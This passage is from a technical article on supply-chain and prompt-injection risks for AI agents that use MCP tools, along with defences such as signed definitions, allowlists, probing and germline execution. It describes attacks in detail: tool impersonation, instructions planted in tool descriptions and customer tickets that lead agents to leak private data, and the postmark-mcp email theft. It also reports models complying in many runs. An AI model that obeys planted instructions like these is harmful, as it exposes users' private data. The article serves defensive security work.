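The main part of the call would then be:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "get_ticket", "arguments": { "id": 4127 } }
}
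```

A pipeline call such as `actions/checkout@v7` at least includes an owner and a version, but the tool call includes neither, and the tool's definition has no version field. The sample request that Model Context Protocol (2026) published with its July revision contains version numbers, but they are for the communication standards and the calling program, so none selects the tool's code.

The approved plan therefore leaves several things open:

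- which server supplies each tool, if the agent connects to more than one
- what the tool definitions will say on the day of the run
- what code each server will run, and what that code does besides returning a result
- what the ticket says, since a customer wrote it
- whether the agent will call tools that the plan doesn't list

The team's configuration usually answers part of the first question, because it lists the servers that the agent connects to. A careful reviewer would read that file as well. After the review, the tool behind an approved name can still change in three ways, none of which alters the plan:

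| What changes | Nearest pipeline counterpart | How the tool call differs |
|---|---|---|
| Another provider answers to the same tool name | An impostor commit, which runs a stranger's code under an official name | An action call names an owner, but a tool call doesn't |
| The provider rewrites the tool definition | None that fits well | The model reads the definition as text and may follow instructions in it |
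| The provider changes the code behind an unchanged definition | Codecov's altered script, or a moved tag | The caller of a remote tool has no commit to pin |

### Another provider under the same name

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, tool names should be unique within a server but can repeat across servers. If the support team connects a second server that also offers `get_ticket`, the agent's software has two tools with the same name. The specification recommends adding a server identifier to each tool name. It advises against using the name a server gives itself as that identifier, because another server may have the same name.

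Tool names can also collide without an attacker. In a post on DEV Community, one developer describes using two servers, one for local files and one for Amazon's cloud storage, that both offered a tool called `list_files`. The developer asked the agent to list an inbox folder that held 12 files. The agent searched the cloud storage instead, with no error, and filled its working memory with about 31,000 tokens of file details, which ruined the session. This is one person's experience and doesn't show how common such mix-ups are.

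Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, studied deliberate collisions in a laboratory. They gave an agent one legitimate server, with a tool that fetches a dataset and stores it, and one server controlled by an attacker. The attacker could choose how to present its own tool but could not touch the agent, the model or the legitimate server. They made twelve versions of the attacker's tool by varying its name (the same as the legitimate tool's or unrelated), its description (copied, unrelated, or copied with added claims such as "officially verified") and its input format (suitable for the task or not). They tested each version 50 times with each of five models, using ten wordings of the same request.

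The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model chose the attacker's tool, for five of the twelve versions:

| Attacker's tool | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same name and description, unsuitable inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same name, unrelated description, suitable inputs | 12 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 28 |
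| Same name and description, suitable inputs | 100 | 6 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Unrelated name, "approved" description, suitable inputs | 4 | 0 | 42 | 20 | 50 |

Copying the name alone almost never worked. Copying the name, the description and a suitable input format fooled three of the models every time, even though half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly avoided the attacker's tool by asking the user which one to use in 94% of those runs. That is safer, but it doesn't work when an agent runs unattended.

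The 100% figures need some caution because a model that sees two nearly identical tools has little to go on. A random choice would pick the attacker's tool about half the time, so something else, perhaps the order in which the software listed the tools, may have influenced the choice. The last row is probably more useful, because it shows that renaming duplicate tools wouldn't solve the problem. An attacker can use a different name and describe the tool as the approved one. Anbiaee and colleagues repeated that test with five unrelated names, and GPT-5.4's rate rose from 4% to an average of 25%. They tested only one kind of task, so the exact rates may not apply to other tools.

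GitHub's lockfiles can reveal that someone else has taken over an action's name, but MCP doesn't require anything comparable. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol, reports that MCP doesn't require servers to prove their identity cryptographically, and that users trust a server based only on its web address or its location on their computer.

### A rewritten definition

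The specification allows a server's list of tools to change. A server can notify the agent's software of a change, and in the specification's sequence, the software then fetches the new list and continues. Nobody has to approve the new definitions first. A server can also tell the software how long to keep its copy of the list, which is five minutes in the specification's example.

Most changes are not malicious. Postmark, which sends email for other companies' software, reports that its official MCP server grew from 4 tools to 24 in about a year. A team that approved the whole server at the start and kept updating it could have given its agent 20 more tools without another review.

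The list of tools may also depend on who requests it, because the specification lets a server show only the tools that the caller's credentials permit. A reviewer who inspects the tools with a personal account may therefore see a different list than the agent does.

A rewritten tool definition is more dangerous for an agent than for a pipeline because a language model reads the tool's description as part of the text that guides its behaviour. GitHub's runner also reads an action's definition, but it looks only for fields such as the inputs and the steps to run, and ignores any advice in the description. Shen and colleagues write that the protocol doesn't check tool descriptions and that most monitoring systems don't see them. The input format can contain a description of each input, which the model reads too.

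Suppose the provider of `get_ticket` adds a sentence to the tool's definition telling the model to include the customer's full account notes in any message it posts. The provider has no access to the team's chat, and the chat server is uncompromised and unchanged. But the model can both read the notes and post to the chat, so it may fetch the notes and pass them to `post_message`. This can happen even if `get_ticket` never runs, because the model reads all the tool definitions before it chooses a tool.

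Steps in one pipeline job can also misuse each other's credentials, because they share a machine. A remote ticket tool can't read the chat server's credentials, so it can only try to get the model to use them. Whether that works depends on the model, and running each tool on a separate machine doesn't prevent it.

Approval can also fail in the software that records it. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) cites MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136), a flaw disclosed in 2025. After a user approved a tool configuration, AI agents in code editors kept trusting it even if someone later changed the program it started. Similarly, a pipeline that refers to a step by tag runs whatever code the tag later points to.

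### New code behind an unchanged definition

A tool definition describes what inputs a tool accepts and what it is supposed to do. The server's owner can replace the tool's code without editing the definition, so a fingerprint of the definition would stay the same.

The caller can't do much about such changes with a remote server, because the code runs on the provider's machines and the caller has no file to hash or copy. Codecov's customers could at least check the script's checksum before running it. The July revision of the protocol also removed sessions, so any request can go to any copy of the server, according to Model Context Protocol. Two calls in one run may reach machines with different code, for instance while the provider is installing an update.

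A team has more control over a server that it installs as a package, because it can name an exact version, but the server's behaviour can still change. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent the same requests to 16 published MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks, with the versions fixed. Of the 59 tools, 7 gave responses that no longer matched the recorded ones. Three of these changed after the researchers reinstalled the same versions, possibly because reinstalling can bring in newer releases of the packages that a server depends on. A fixed program can also query an online service that changes. Chen and colleagues don't report that any of the changes was hostile, but a team that had approved these tools would still have been relying on their earlier behaviour.

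Agents also depend on ordinary software packages, which is how the LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 reached developers of AI applications.

### The postmark-mcp package

The best-documented attack through a deployed MCP server took place in September 2025. Postmark had put its MCP server's code on GitHub. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, someone copied that code and published it on npm as `postmark-mcp`. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not yet published its own server on npm, so the name was free.

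The early versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of outgoing emails to an outside address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) also gives 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. Such emails often contain password reset links, invoices and internal messages.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 and found no notable difference except the hidden recipient added to each email. The sending tool therefore kept its name, description and inputs. After each email, it still returned a confirmation to the model that named the intended recipient but not the hidden one. The server also still reported its version as 1.0.0. A user who had to confirm each email would have seen the correct recipient, subject and text, because the server added the hidden address only after receiving the call.

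In the code that Snyk published, the line copies emails sent with the tool for ordinary emails but not those sent with the tool for templates, so the theft was slightly narrower than Koi's description of it as copying every email.

Accounts of the attack also stress the trust that the package earned over fifteen clean versions. Snyk dates the first to 15 September and the last, 1.0.18, to 17 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the first hostile version to 17 September as well. The package was therefore clean for about two days, and a review on the first day would have found nothing wrong with the code. Waiting three days before installing any new release would have delayed even the clean versions until after the hostile ones appeared, but would not by itself have revealed the hostile ones. The package was gone from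 npm by 25 September.

It is unclear how many people lost emails. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, reports more than 1,643 downloads in total. Koi, which sells a product that screens such packages, reports 1,500 a week. It acknowledges guessing that a fifth of these were in active use, and from that estimates 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Repeated installations also count as downloads, so there may be far fewer users than downloads.

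GitHub's repair of the `changed-files` tags reached everyone who called the action by tag. But when the developer deleted `postmark-mcp` from npm after Koi's questions, installed copies kept sending out emails. Each user had to hear of the attack, remove the package and replace any credentials that had passed through it.

A team that pinned version 1.0.15 would have avoided the hidden copies, but it would still have been running a stranger's package under Postmark's name. The attack combined impersonation with a later code change. The team could have detected the impersonation before installing the package by checking Postmark's documentation, which didn't list it.

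### Servers that turn dishonest after several calls

The `postmark-mcp` server stole data without the model's help. Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested a different threat in the laboratory: a server that returns correct results at first, then false or incomplete ones, while its tool definitions stay the same. A check before deployment would therefore find only correct results.

The benchmark has 360 tasks, ten for each combination of nine attacks and four areas (navigation, financial analysis, browser automation and code repository management). GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the tasks. The agent could make up to 15 tool calls per task, and the server began returning false results after a set number of them. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer relied on the false result, and failed if the agent answered correctly or pointed out the manipulation.

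The six models tested were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.5 Flash. Attacks succeeded in 69.5% of the sessions in which the agent received a false result, with rates from 60.2% for GPT-5 to 74.1% for GPT-4.1.

In one of the nine attacks, applied to the ticket plan, the agent would request ticket 4127, and the server would return the genuine text of another ticket, which the agent would then summarise. Attacks of this kind succeeded 90.6% of the time. The agent could hardly detect the swap, because the text is real and in the right format, and nothing else in the plan could contradict it.

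The 69.5% average includes an attack in which the server returns nothing useful, which succeeded in nearly every session because an agent can't report data it never received. Rostamzadeh and colleagues say the honest opening made the agents less suspicious, but they leave varying its length to future work, so the average doesn't show how much the opening contributed. Many of the false answers might have fooled the agents on the first call.

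Agents were better at resisting direct attempts to steal secrets. Servers that tried to get an agent to reveal keys or other private data from outside its task succeeded in 5% to 11% of sessions, depending on the model. Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that attempts to steal data generally fail, but in their tests an attack that collected data bit by bit through several tools worked on Claude Opus 4.8 in 55% of sessions. Another attack removed the labels that mark data as private, and the agents then disclosed the data in 91% of sessions.

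They also built a filter that learns what a server's answers look like during the honest calls and blocks later answers that don't fit. It cut the attacks' average success rate to 42.7% and wrongly flagged 7.7% of ordinary answers. It did little against attacks that swapped one genuine record for another, which still succeeded 74% of the time. It would not have caught `postmark-mcp` either, because that server's answers didn't change.

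All the tasks involved looking things up. None required the agent to pay a bill or merge code, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much harm a false answer would do in that kind of work.

### Calls that nobody planned

A reviewer can trace most of a pipeline's calls beforehand, including those inside other actions. But an agent can decide to make a new call mid-run, after reading something that did not exist when the reviewer approved the plan.

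The ticket plan is open to this because anyone who can file a ticket can write text that the agent will read. The text might tell the agent to read a private file and email its contents to a stranger, and an agent with file and email tools may do so. This requires neither a hostile server nor a change to any tool. The closest pipeline counterpart is the `elementary-data` compromise, in which a workflow ran a stranger's comment as a command.

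Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, measured how many existing tools could serve such an attack. They collected 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools from two public directories and a list on GitHub. A language model read the tool descriptions, people checked its judgements, and the team then ran the suspicious tools in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7%, that could do at least one of the three jobs the attack needs:

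| Job in the attack | Tools that could do it |
|---|---|
| Bring in text that an outsider may have written | 487 |
| Read private data | 406 |
| Send data to an outside address | 190 |

These tools are on 370 of the servers, or 27.2%. Nearly all of them do what their users want, since reading files and sending emails are ordinary tasks, so 8.7% is not the share of faulty tools. The true number of usable tools is probably higher, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts with outside services that the team could not easily get.

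Zhao and colleagues then combined popular tools into ten chains, with one tool for each job, and ran each chain ten times in Cursor. Private data got out in 36 of the 100 runs, and at least once in nine of the ten chains. One chain succeeded eight times, while another, designed to hide stolen work plans in the name of a music collection, never succeeded. The tests used planted web pages and the team's own accounts, and Cursor ran every call without asking for approval. They show that the attack is possible with real tools, but they are not evidence of thefts from actual users.

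The results depended heavily on the model. The team tested one chain, which fetched a web page, read a file and sent an email, with seven model settings in up to five agent programs. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused in all 75 of their runs, while DeepSeek R1 sent out the data in 45 of 60 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75. The results also varied by agent program. GPT-4.1 never complied when it ran in Cline, an agent for the editor VS Code, but did so in 9 of 15 runs in OpenAI's Codex.

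All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist more of the planted instructions. But a team can't tell from the plan how well its model resists them, and that may change when the team switches to a cheaper model. A plan that doesn't name its model also leaves the level of resistance undetermined.

Software that lets each task use only its listed tool would block the theft of the private file, because the ticket plan has no tool for reading files. It would not stop the ticket's author from influencing the summary. The `post` task would still send the support channel whatever text the model wrote, and the team would read it as the agent's own account of the ticket.

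## Approving an agent task graph that calls outside tools

Approving the ticket plan means approving little more than two tool names. To approve the tools themselves, the team needs a second file, similar to a lockfile for actions, that records each tool's provider and its definition at the time of the review. The agent's software compares every call with this file. MCP users have to set this up themselves because, according to Shen and colleagues, the protocol has no built-in way to check that a tool hasn't changed since the user approved it.

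### The procedure

1. List every tool the agent can call, with its provider, including tools that no task uses. The model reads the definitions of all of them, so disconnect any server the plan doesn't need.
2. Record each provider's identity, meaning the server's address and, if the provider signs its work, its public key. For a server that the team installs as a package, record the exact version and a hash of its files as well.
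3. Save a copy of each tool definition and a hash of it.
4. Let each task call only the tool it names, and refuse anything else before a request leaves the machine.
5. Set which data each task receives and which credential it may use.
6. Stop the agent and ask for fresh approval when anything on record changes, including the model.

For the ticket plan, the record might look like this in an invented format:

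```yaml
model: <name and version>
providers:
  tickets: { address: tickets.example.com, key: <public key> }
  chat:    { address: chat.example.com, key: <public key> }
tasks:
  read:
    tool: tickets/get_ticket
    definition: sha256-<hash>
    credential: read one ticket
  summarise:
    tool: none
  post:
    tool: chat/post_message
    definition: sha256-<hash>
    credential: post to the support channel
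```

The tool names now include a provider, so a second server offering `get_ticket` can't replace the first. In tests by Anbiaee and colleagues, the attacker's server could replace the original this way.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure separately, but not the whole. They have built working systems that check a provider's signature, refuse unlisted tools and limit the data that an installed tool can pass on. There is less evidence for hashing definitions, mainly a published design and counts of how often the rule would interrupt people. The remaining parts carry over from pipeline practice: a narrow credential for each task, a record that colleagues review like any other file, and reading a package's code before approving it. It also seems wise for the agent's software to hold the credentials and attach them to approved calls, so that the model never sees them.

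### Signed and versioned definitions

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes how an agent could notice a rewritten tool definition. The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, an extension to MCP, gives each definition a version number, a list of the permissions the tool needs and a digital signature. The provider signs the definition with a private key, and the agent's software checks the signature with the matching public key. The software might come with the public key or get it from a registry that the user trusts.

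When a definition arrives, the software works through these steps:

1. It checks the signature and rejects the tool if the check fails.
2. It looks for an earlier approval of the same tool. If there is none, it asks the user to approve the tool.
3. If the version number has gone up, it asks the user to approve the new version.
4. If the version number is the same, it compares a hash of the definition with the saved one. If they differ, it logs possible tampering and asks the user again.
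5. It saves the version, hash and permissions that the user approved.

Suppose the provider of `get_ticket` adds a sentence telling the model to put the customer's account notes in its messages. The software asks the user to approve the change whether or not the provider raises the version number. The user may still approve it because the signature is valid and they want the agent to work, so the software should show the old and new text side by side, as a code review does.

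Bhatt and colleagues also want the definition to include a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests that the service behind the tool accepts and the answers it returns. They argue that this would make changes behind the tool visible, but it would reveal only changes to the interface, because a provider can rewrite its code without touching the contract. The `postmark-mcp` package, for example, kept its tool definitions unchanged when it became malicious. Its publisher could also have signed every version with their own valid key.

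The design also checks each call with a separate program, called a policy engine, which decides whether this tool may perform this action on this resource for this user at this time. The engine can forbid certain sequences of calls, such as reading private notes and then posting a message. Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that the design is feasible, but they report no measurements. They expect the extra checks to slow calls down. They warn that the rules are hard to write and that both providers and agent software would have to adopt the scheme.

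A rule that asks for approval after every change can become a nuisance. *SchemaCaps* (2026) counted how many fresh approvals different rules would have required for updates to existing tools:

| When the software asks again | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Anything in the definition changes | 2,004 |
| The input format changes | 1,197 |
| The input format accepts something it refused before | 693 |

The top two rows differ by 807 updates, 40% of the total, in which only a description or title changed. Most of those were probably harmless rewording, but an attacker can give the model new instructions by changing the description alone. The method *SchemaCaps* proposes examines the input format and ignores descriptions, and the paper acknowledges that a server could change its behaviour and edit only the description without triggering a question. For a plan that handles private data, the 2,004 questions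 are probably worth asking, and a team can reduce the number it has to answer by connecting fewer servers.

The rule in the last row prompts for approval least often, but it silently accepted 22 changes that the paper's own method would have flagged. That method classified seven of them as giving the agent more authority and could not classify the other 15.

Existing software does little to check whether a tool has changed since it was approved. In September 2026, *SchemaCaps* tested what happens when an approved tool starts to accept more inputs. MCP's own TypeScript toolkit didn't compare the old and new definitions, and it sent calls in the wider format. The security scanner mcp-scan fingerprinted only the tool's description, so it gave no warning. The documentation for two popular agent programs, Claude Desktop and Cursor, describes tool approval but doesn't explain what happens when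 a tool's definition changes. A team that wants to detect these changes will probably have to build the check itself.

A server may also send the same definition with its fields in a different order, which would change the hash and raise a false alarm, so the software should sort the fields before hashing.

### A closed list of tools

Enclawed, a company that makes software for running AI agents, wanted its agent to use Google's MCP servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Connecting them in the usual way would have offered the model every tool on those servers, including any that delete mail. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes the check the company put between the model and the servers.

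The software keeps an entry for each server, with its address, the tools the agent may call there and the sensitivity of the data involved. When the model requests a tool, the software looks for the exact name on that server's list. If the name isn't there, the software refuses the call before sending anything over the network. It also can't call a server that has no entry. If a provider adds tools later, as Postmark did, the agent can't call them until someone adds them to the list.

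A server can also prove its identity with a clearance document, a small signed file at a fixed address on its site. The document names the server and its publisher, and gives the most sensitive kind of data the server may handle, on a scale such as public, internal, confidential and restricted. The agent's software accepts the document only if it meets all these conditions:

- The signer's key is on the software's own list of trusted keys and has not expired.
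- The team allows that signer to vouch for the stated level.
- The signature matches the document's contents.
- The level is high enough for the data the agent will send.
- The document is valid for the address the agent is contacting, if it lists any addresses.

The software can lock its list of trusted keys at startup, so nobody can add a key while the agent is running. It repeats the clearance check at each call and logs every decision. Each log entry depends on a hash of the one before, which exposes later deletions. A failed check blocks the connection in the stricter of the product's two editions but only triggers a warning in the open edition, so a team has to know which one it runs.

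Metere tested the checks with inputs designed to get past them. The language model Llama 3.2 generated 27,025 different tool names, many of them allowed names with invisible characters, altered letters or an extra command added. The software rejected all of them and sent nothing over the network. It also rejected 14,378 forged clearance documents that the model generated.

These large totals mostly confirm that the code follows its design, since a check for an exact name can't accept one that differs by a character, and a model without the private key can't produce a valid signature. The tests were more useful when they exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which didn't check whether a genuine clearance document belonged to the server presenting it.

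The evidence on false alarms is limited. In the smaller, hand-checked set of tests, the software accepted both allowed tool names and both valid documents. In a live test with Gmail, it let an allowed tool through and refused an unlisted one. Metere gives no figures for delay or for how often the software blocks legitimate work.

Google doesn't publish a clearance document, and Metere writes that public MCP servers generally don't yet. For Gmail, Enclawed relied on a file it signed itself, which lists Google's address and the allowed tools. A support team could sign a similar file for its ticket service today without the provider's help. This would identify the server by its web address and the matching encryption certificate.

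The approach doesn't look inside the tools it allows. Metere leaves changes after admission to a separate monitor, which would compare each tool's current definition with the one the agent first saw. The monitor could use the verified server identity to check that both definitions came from the same provider.

### Checking a tool by its answers

If a provider changes a tool's code but not its definition, the team can still compare the tool's answers with earlier ones. Chen and colleagues built a system, ProbeID, to do this.

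At approval, ProbeID sends the tool up to 512 test requests, called probes, and saves the answers. When the agent wants to use the tool, ProbeID sends some or all of the same probes again. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and scores each new answer from 0 (identical to the saved one) to 1 (completely different). It accepts the tool if the average score *d* is small enough:

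```
d ≤ s + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )
```

Here *s* is how much the genuine tool's answers varied between two runs at approval, *m* is the number of probes, and *δ* is the accepted risk of a wrong decision, which Chen and colleagues set at 5%. For a tool that always gives the same answers, *s* is 0 and the limit is 0.24 with 32 probes and 0.06 with 512, so more probes reveal smaller changes.

The scoring method matters as much as the number of probes. In the experiments, a falsified tool for converting units of mass changed one field in answers with several fields. The usual score gives credit for the fields that still match, so *d* was only 0.13, which is below 0.24. ProbeID accepted the tool with 32 probes but rejected it with 512. With a stricter score that counts any difference as 1, *d* rose to 0.65 and ProbeID rejected the tool with 32 probes.

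To test whether this protects an agent, Chen and colleagues ran 16 tasks from a public benchmark, using servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced each server with one that kept the same names and definitions but gave some false answers. They then repeated the agent's calls on the genuine servers to find which values were wrong.

| | Wrong values the agent received | Tasks affected | Probes sent |
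|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Usual score, up to 512 probes | 20 | 9 of 16 | 126,428 |
| Stricter score, up to 32 probes | 22 | 8 of 16 | 8,412 |

The stricter score gave about the same protection with a fifteenth of the probes. It suits these tools because they normally answer the same request in the same way, and it would work less well with tools whose answers vary.

ProbeID raised no false alarms in the agent runs with genuine servers. With up to 512 probes, it checked tools 269 times and made an average of 502 extra calls per check. The agent made only 1,417 calls of its own in the run with genuine servers and the full check. ProbeID also needed 76,174 calls to record the original answers, and the team repeated them all to measure normal variation for the stricter score. A full check took less than a second for a local tool but about four minutes for an online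 weather tool.

All the remaining wrong values came from two tools whose false answers the probes never triggered. One calculates with a stored table of numbers. The probes requested tables that did not exist, so the genuine and false versions both returned an error. The other converts several units at once. ProbeID could generate only seven different requests for it, and none used a falsified conversion. Sending more probes would not have exposed either tool.

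The benchmark's own scoring recorded every task as successful in every run, including runs in which the agent had worked with false values.

Chen and colleagues also applied the stricter score to the 59 published tools they had tracked for eleven weeks. ProbeID refused four tools, including three of the seven that had changed. One of the other changed tools varied too much to judge, and the remaining three had only one saved probe each.

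Legitimate updates cause refusals too. In a further study with read-only tools, ProbeID, using the full set of probes and the usual score, refused all 16 tools whose providers had reworded their error messages and five of seven local tools that had gained a harmless extra field. These updates were simulated, so the counts don't predict how often a real provider would cause a refusal. Under the approval procedure, someone should review the change after a refusal and record new answers.

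The support team could use old, closed tickets as probes for `get_ticket`, because their text shouldn't change. It would need many tickets and would have to choose among them secretly each time, since a dishonest provider could learn to answer a fixed set correctly. Every probe of `post_message` would post a message. Chen and colleagues advise running such probes in a copy of the service that the team can reset, but a customer of an online chat service may not have one. ProbeID also can't detect a tool that gives the right answer and secretly does something else, as `postmark-mcp` did.

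### Why a signature isn't enough

A signature shows that the holder of a key released an exact set of files, but not what those files do with the data they receive. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) points out a second weakness, that agents usually start an installed MCP server once and keep it running. One process then sees the inputs of every call in the session, and hostile code inside it can save data from one call and send it out during another.

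One example is a signed tool that extracts text from scanned documents by sending them to an outside service. The agent first uses it on a salary sheet, which the service must not receive, and the tool saves the sheet. Later the agent uses the tool on an invoice, which the service may receive, and the tool adds the saved salary sheet to the request. The signature is valid, the destination is on the allowed list, and the agent gets the invoice text it requested.

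Aun and colleagues ran this tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts which files a tool can open and which addresses it can contact. The defence blocked a different tool that tried to send data to an unlisted address. But the salary sheet leaked through the permitted service in all three trials under each of the defence's seven configurations. The defence controls where a tool connects but not what it sends there, so the leak isn't the result of a programming error.

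Reading the code doesn't reliably find such tools either. After the researchers disguised the code of their 52 hostile releases, an automated scan flagged only one. A trial run of three calls with planted data flagged 28. It missed some that were triggered only by a particular moment or document.

Their remedy, called germline execution, limits what the tool's code can see:

1. The agent's software loads the tool into a clean process, the germline, which never receives user data.
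2. For each call, it works out which documents each destination may see.
3. It copies the clean process once for each different set of documents and gives each copy only its own set. The other documents arrive as names without contents.
4. A separate program, the broker, makes every network request. It delivers a request only if it came from the copy made for that destination.
5. The software destroys the copies when the call ends.

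The team gives each document *x* a set of labels ℓ(*x*) and each destination *d* a set of permitted labels *c*(*d*). A document may go to a destination only if ℓ(*x*) ⊆ *c*(*d*), meaning that every label on the document is permitted there. For example, if an invoice is labeled *finance*, a salary sheet is labeled *hr*, and a text-extraction service is permitted only *finance*, the rule blocks sending the salary sheet to the service but not the invoice.

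If the agent passes the invoice and the salary sheet in one call, the software makes two copies of the tool. One copy gets only the invoice, and the broker sends its requests to the outside service. The other copy gets both documents and returns a result to the agent, which is allowed to see both. The broker never sends this copy's requests to the service, but compares them with the first copy's. If they differ, the tool may have tried to put the salary sheet into a request, and the broker saves the evidence for a later check.

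Aun and colleagues compared this method with other defences on 51 attacks, running each three times:

| Defence | Runs that leaked data, of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check | 114 |
| Signature check, and labels on the tool's answers | 108 |
| The same, with limits on files and addresses | 51 |
| The same, with a new process for every call | 15 |
| One clean copy per call, holding all the documents | 9 |
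| Germline execution | 0 |

Starting a new process for every call removed most of the leaks, because it stopped tools from saving data between calls. Removing the rest required separate copies for separate destinations. Every defence in the table allowed all the harmless calls to complete, with no false alarms. An agent using Qwen3-32B also completed all seven of its tasks under germline execution without a leak.

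Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. Aun and colleagues also made 780 calls to four unmodified official MCP servers. The answers matched those of the unprotected servers, apart from the time reported by a clock tool. The typical delay rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110, which a user waiting for a language model would hardly notice.

The researchers wrote the attacks in the table themselves and counted a leak only when they found planted text at a destination that should not have received it. They also prove that the method prevents these leaks if the copies are isolated and the team sets the labels correctly. The proof does not cover signals that a tool could send through the timing of its requests. Someone also has to label every document, and a salary sheet labeled *finance* would still reach the outside service.

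Germline execution restricts what data a request contains but not what action it triggers. Aun and colleagues give the example of a delete command, which can do harm without any secret data. The method would probably have missed `postmark-mcp` for the same reason. Postmark's email service was a permitted destination and was allowed to see the email, and the malicious line of code only added another recipient.

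### The ticket plan, case by case

The table shows the procedure applied to the three tasks, on the assumption that both services run on their providers' machines and that the software gives the model its saved copies of the definitions, not the servers' current ones.

| | `read` | `summarise` | `post` |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team records | Ticket server's address and key, hash of `get_ticket`, a credential that can only read tickets | Model, instructions, no tools | Chat server's address and key, hash of `post_message`, a credential for the support channel only |
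| What the software checks at each call | Server, definition, and that the number belongs to the new ticket | That the model requests no tool | Server, definition, and that the channel is `support` |
| The provider rewrites the definition | The run stops until someone approves the new text | No effect, because the model gets only saved definitions | The run stops before anything reaches the channel |
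| Another provider offers the same tool name | The software refuses the call, because the address and key don't match | No effect | The software refuses the call |
| The remote service changes its code and keeps its definition | **The call goes through** | The model summarises whatever it receives | **The call goes through** |

The software should compare all the definitions before the first task begins. Otherwise a change to `post_message` would stop the run after the agent had already read the ticket. The software must also repeat the comparison at each call, because a server can return a harmless definition when the agent connects and a different one a minute later.

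The credentials limit the harm in the last row. A compromised ticket service can return false text or copy tickets to an outsider, but it already holds those tickets and can't use the chat credential. A compromised chat service receives a three-sentence summary, not the ticket or the customer's account notes, though the model could include details it shouldn't.

If the ticket service starts returning altered text, the team might notice by repeating its saved probes. But if the service copies tickets elsewhere and still returns the right text, every recorded item matches, so the probes won't reveal the copying. Germline execution doesn't help with a remote service, because the team can't copy a process running on someone else's machine. The agent's software can only treat every reply as if it contained the most sensitive data the service is allowed to see. In one test, that rule blocked three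 public posts based on an honest remote tool's answers, while ordinary labels blocked one.

A provider could help by proving what software it runs. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) tests a design in which a gate in front of a remote tool checks the caller's identity and permission at each call, along with fresh evidence about the running software. The design blocked all six kinds of misuse tested, including calls to the wrong tool and steps inserted into a planned sequence. A version that used short-lived permissions but no software evidence blocked four. The provider has to support the software check, and the customer needs to know which software to expect, so each routine update would need a new approval.

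Where a provider offers its server as a package, the team can install a fixed version on its own machine. The server's own code then can't change after approval, unless it fetches more code when it runs. Shen and colleagues warn that some servers load their main program from elsewhere at startup, as Codecov's pinned action did. An installed ticket server would also still need to get the text of each ticket from the ticket service, which the provider can change at any time.
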